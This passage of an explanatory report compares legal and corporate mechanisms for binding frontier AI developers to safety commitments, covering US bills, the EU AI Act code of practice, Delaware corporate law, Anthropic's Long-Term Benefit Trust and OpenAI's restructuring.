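Congress could override the states but had not done so by early December. The main proposal, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

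Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would replace those laws and be stricter in one important way. The government would license independent organisations to decide whether a very large developer's framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, as King of the Foundation for American Innovation explains. A company could still rewrite its framework, but a weaker one might fail the assessment. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

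Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trump remains president until January 2029. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that both parties are interested in frontier safety rules, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. A company planning for the next two years therefore must comply with state laws that a single federal statute could displace.

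### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply.

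A company joins the code by sending a signed form to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Since the code is voluntary, a signatory can leave, but it would still have all its duties under the Act and would have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

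Signatories write their own frameworks, as in California, but the code prescribes much more of the content. They must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, but as a signatory it must still assess harmful manipulation. Each company sets and must justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it may go ahead with a model only if it finds that the risks meet those criteria.

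A signatory can change its framework at any time, as long as the framework remains "state of the art". It must record how and why it made the change, and give the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming the change. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. Californians may therefore learn more about a change than Europeans do, although officials in Europe receive more information than those in California.

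No company can amend the code on its own. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers and others, and the Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and helping with revisions, especially as harmonised standards appear.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since 2 August 2026, although they have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer for breaking the Act, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Commission must take promises made under the code into account when setting the amount.

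### Dropping a promised safeguard

The developer in the departure test had promised outside testers six weeks with every new model, and its new managers would gain $30 million by releasing the next one immediately. Suppose the promise is part of its framework in all three places, and the managers want to delete it.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public, up to 30 days after the change | Public, up to 30 days after the change | To the AI Office, within five business days |
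| Reasons | Published justification | Published justification | Record of how and why |
| What must remain | A description of its approach to outside assessment | A description of its approach to outside assessment | Qualified outside evaluators, with limited exceptions |
| Maximum fine for a breach | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

In California, a developer could delete a published promise to use outside testers, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. A new sentence saying that the company involves outside testers "where practicable" would probably be enough to satisfy the law. From January, the developer could do the same in New York.

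In the EU, developers could shorten the six weeks for outside testing if testers still had adequate time. Dropping outside testing altogether would fall below the code's minimum, unless the new model was about as safe as one that had already gone through the process, or the developers had searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The managers might instead leave the promise in place and break it. Without any legal penalty, this would cost them $18 million in rearranged plans, internal argument and lost trust. If California and New York each counted the release as one violation and imposed the maximum fine for a first offence, the fines would add $2 million. The total of $20 million would still be less than the $30 million gain. Rewriting the promise before the release would avoid the fines.

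The European fine could change the decision. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. Even a 3% chance of that fine would add $18 million to the expected cost, bringing the total to $38 million, and the managers would then wait. However, the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act, and a developer that had replaced the outside testers with another serious check would have a reasonable defence.

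California and New York make developers follow and disclose their own rules but leave them largely free to rewrite those rules. The duty to give reasons for a change restrains developers a little, because the reasons have to be honest. If the managers wrote that six weeks of testing had proved useless when their real motive was the $30 million, they could be making a false statement about how they manage catastrophic risk. Staff who knew the truth could report them. In the EU, developers may rewrite much of their rules, but officials can object if too little is left.

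### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to include duties that companies could not rewrite. In June 2026 the company proposed mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

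These duties differ in how much discretion they would leave the company. A mandatory risk assessment would add little to SB 53 if each developer still chose its own methods and thresholds. Outside testing would constrain developers more, but a company that picks and pays its testers can look for lenient ones. Managers could not remove evaluators whom the law had placed inside the company, and only the government could lift an order against a training run. The 90-day waiting period would be the hardest to dispute, because anyone can check the dates, but someone would first have to decide which models qualify as much stronger.

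Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". The worry is that established companies ask for rules they can afford and newcomers cannot, and then influence the officials who apply them. Trump had made nearly the opposite complaint in September, when he wrote that such regulation, if strongly implemented, would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both men could be right only if the rules turned out to be weak in practice.

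The details of the June proposal answer part of the objection. It would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, so a typical start-up would be exempt. The November waiting period could also set Anthropic back. If Anthropic were 180 days ahead of a foreign rival that worked at the same speed but didn't have to wait, a 75-day delay with each new generation would eliminate its lead by the third. Still, a smaller American developer that had just passed either threshold would have to meet all the requirements, while Anthropic would already have large teams doing this work.

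The other half of the objection is harder to answer. Moving a decision from the company to a government office stops the next chief executive from reversing it by revising a policy, but it gives people much more reason to influence the office's staff and leadership. The office would need people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate. A later administration could also appoint officials who rarely use the power to block training, which would weaken the constraint without any change to the companies' frameworks.

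## Charters, trusts and control of the board

A company can take a decision away from its managers without waiting for a law, by giving others, such as its shareholders, a trust or a charity, a say over changes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this. Both are Delaware companies, so Delaware law determines how far they can bind later boards.

### What a board may not do to its successors

In August 1998 the software company Mentor Graphics offered to buy Quickturn, which made equipment for checking chip designs, for about 50% more than its share price. Quickturn's directors thought the offer too low, and Mentor tried to get shareholders to replace them. The directors first changed the by-laws so that any meeting requested by shareholders would take place at least 90 days after the request. They then changed Quickturn's "poison pill", a plan that makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive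 by letting other shareholders buy stock cheaply. A board can normally cancel a poison pill, but the change barred newly elected directors from doing so for six months if it would help whoever had backed their election.

That December, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down the six-month ban in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*. Section 141(a) of Delaware's company law puts the board in charge of a company unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Quickturn's charter contained no such limit, so a new board would have full power from its first day. The old directors had wanted to make their successors learn what the company was worth before selling it. That is a respectable reason for a delay, but the court held that a board cannot impose one on the next board. The by-law, which slowed down shareholders who wanted to replace the directors, survived because a lower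 court had upheld it and Mentor did not appeal that point.

If an AI developer's board resolved to bar later boards from weakening the company's safety policy for two years, the resolution would presumably fail in the same way.

### Charters and shareholder agreements

A company's charter can bind later boards in a way that a board resolution cannot. The charter is a public document that the company files with the state. To amend it, the board normally has to propose the change and holders of a majority of the shares have to approve it. The charter can also require a larger majority or the consent of one class of shares. A class consent requirement gives the holders of that class a veto that no later board can remove by itself.

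Some companies have tried to get the same result by contract, which is quicker and needs no shareholder vote. One day before its shares began trading, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The board had to get his written consent for 18 categories of action, covering almost everything a board does. Laster (2024), the judge in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, held these requirements invalid. The company had argued that all contracts limit a board, since a firm with an exclusive supplier cannot buy elsewhere, and that a court has no way to decide which limits go too far. Laster replied that people can tell an ordinary commercial contract from one that governs the company, even though both restrict the board. This agreement had no commercial purpose and made Ken Moelis the real board. Laster added that he could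 have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter.

The Delaware General Assembly disagreed with the result and changed the law that summer. Its *SB313* added a paragraph, now in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, that lets a company make such contracts with present or future shareholders. The company can promise not to take certain actions, or to take them only with somebody's consent, and the shareholder can sue if it breaks the promise. The contract cannot override the charter or do anything Delaware law would forbid a charter to do.

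In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision, but only because the shareholder had sued nine years after the agreement became public. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that the judges did not decide whether the 18 requirements were valid. The new law did not settle the case either, because it does not apply retroactively.

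An AI developer could now sell a single share to a safety charity and sign a contract with the charity promising never to release a model without six weeks of outside testing. Later boards would have to keep the promise or face a lawsuit. However, the charity could agree to cancel the contract, like the third party in Schelling's example of the house buyer. Shareholders might also be able to override the promise by amending the charter, since the contract can't be enforced against the company where it conflicts with the charter.

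### Public-benefit status

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is the company that now runs OpenAI's business. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. An ordinary company's directors must ultimately serve its shareholders.

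Delaware's public benefit corporation status gives directors more freedom but does little to bind them. They owe no duty to the people the company is supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and the directors win if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. Until 2020 a company needed two-thirds of its shareholders' votes to give up the status, but now an ordinary charter amendment is enough.

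The first ruling on how public benefit corporation law applies to a change of control came in July 2026. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed money. Two of its lenders offered it on terms that would raise their combined holding from about 25% of the shares to nearly 85%. Shareholders with more than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one. Cook (2026), the judge in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit. Cook held that directors selling control of a public benefit corporation do not have to seek only the best price, as directors of other corporations must, and that the statute protected the committee's decision.

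Directors who delayed a profitable model for safety reasons could expect the same protection. So could later directors who decided to release it.

The public benefit stated in a charter can also change. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic promised in its 2021 charter to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to the "long term benefit of humanity". Hardly any decision would clearly violate either wording.

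### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has gone further by giving a trust the power to elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust holds its power through a special class of shares, Class T, and gained it in stages as time passed and the company raised money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped to design the trust, traces it to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful.

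Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Since then, existing trustees have chosen new ones in consultation with the company, Anthropic explained in January 2026. Trustees own no shares and get no part of the profits, according to Anthropic's announcement about the economist Ben Bernanke.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board as it stood in early October, before the company went public. It had seven seats, and the trust filled four of them. One of the four was vacant, which mattered because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If Amodei and the two other directors whom shareholders had elected voted together, they could defeat the trust's three. The trust could end this by filling the seat. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace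 directors until the board is willing to do so.

It is harder to find out how the trust can lose its power. The lawyers who designed it explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength without knowing more about its terms. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found the required majorities in earlier charters, but its author remained concerned. By October 2026, loops reported, the charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust and required the trust's consent to convert its special share into an ordinary one. The trust agreement, which was not public, presumably still contained a way to dissolve the trust.

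Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to go public sets no end date for the trust's power but allows for amendment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The company also planned for what would happen if someone with no commitment to its mission obtained the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

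The trust gained some less secure powers in April 2026. Anthropic must now brief the trustees regularly on training, tests and safeguards. The trustees can also demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, the company's regular account of how dangerous its models are. Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and it asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. This gives the trustees a source of information other than the managers they are supposed to check. But these powers are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board only has to consult the trust before amending it. The trustees' best protection is that they can replace directors who try to take the powers away.

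### The founders' share

Through a company called Founder LLC, Anthropic's seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to cast those votes, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that the majority decides. Public shareholders together have 49.9%, so they cannot outvote Founder LLC.

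With seven founders, four must agree. If only three were left, two people could direct 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg reports that the arrangement ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, and one group is elected each year. Someone who bought most of the shares would need two annual elections to replace most of the shareholder-elected directors, and would still face the trust's majority.

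The founders may also be able to protect the trust. If its terms count votes the way they are counted on general shareholder matters, no large majority could form against the trust without the founders' votes. But the founders couldn't abolish the trust alone, because their 50.1% of the votes is not a large majority.

The trust is meant to limit Anthropic's managers, but its power also frees them from one of the usual limits. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

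### How OpenAI rewrote its structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but left the nonprofit's board in control and limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. If an investor's $10 million had grown to $3 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion.

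The nonprofit's board used its control on 17 November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Nobody had disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss him, but that right was of little use when the staff could leave together.

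In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would get shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work. State attorneys general make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purposes, and OpenAI had to satisfy two of them because it is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Because OpenAI had started as a charity, outside officials still had power over it ten years later.

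The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025 and abolished the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the price rises enough. The two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions. Jennings's published terms include these:

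- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
- A safety committee of the foundation can order extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
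- The company must give Jennings's office advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The fourth condition was necessary because nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. The foundation's consent is therefore weak protection against a change the company's directors want. The states' terms are firmer. California's are in a signed memorandum, which OpenAI should not be able to amend without the attorney general's agreement. Delaware's attorney general can go to court if OpenAI departs from the conditions, although advance notice alone gives the office time to object but no veto. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor might take less interest.

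### The two structures compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share decides the other seats | The foundation appoints all the directors |
| Who chooses those people | The trustees, in consultation with the company | The foundation's own directors |
| Whose consent a change needs | The trust's, to convert its special share, though a large majority of shareholders may be able to change the trust itself | The foundation's, and the attorney general's for terms agreed with California |
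| What the public can read | The charter, but in early October 2026 not the trust agreement | The main conditions that the two states set |
| Who can sue | Shareholders, and for the trust's terms also the company | Shareholders and the two attorneys general |

Going public made it much easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue. Investors in a public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to sue over how its directors balance interests, but in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports Anthropic expected, 2% would have been worth $30 billion. But these shareholders are more likely to complain that the company is too cautious than too reckless, and the statute protects directors against both complaints. The trust agreement can be enforced separately, by the company or by groups of shareholders who have held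 enough stock for long enough.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI answers to officials who represent the public. Neither structure gives people whom a dangerous model might harm a way to go to court, but Californians can at least write to Attorney General Bonta or vote for another candidate.

### Does a second decision-maker help?

Neither structure does much to limit what the people in charge can decide. Anthropic's trustees could conclude that humanity benefits from a faster release, and nothing in the trust's published terms would stop them. OpenAI's condition on safety is more specific, because it rules out one motive. But directors who wanted to release a risky model could still argue, perhaps sincerely, that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

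Supporters can reply that a second body prevents some bad reversals even if its instructions are vague. Suppose managers would wrongly approve a harmful change 30% of the time, and trustees, judging independently, would do so equally often. Both would approve it only 9% of the time. Requiring both to approve would also block more good changes, because if each would approve a good change 90% of the time, both would approve it only 81% of the time. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile when a mistake could be catastrophic.

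The benefit shrinks if the second body usually follows the first. If the trustees followed the managers two-thirds of the time and judged for themselves the rest of the time, the harmful change would get through 23% of the time. OpenAI's overlapping boards make this problem more likely. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but they get most of their information from the company, so the power to order outside reviews may matter more than it seems to.

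The second body's influence also depends on whether it has to agree beforehand. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release. Anthropic's trustees have a comparable veto only over Risk Reports that rely heavily on what competitors are doing. On other decisions, they would have to replace directors to change the outcome, and the model might already be in use by then.
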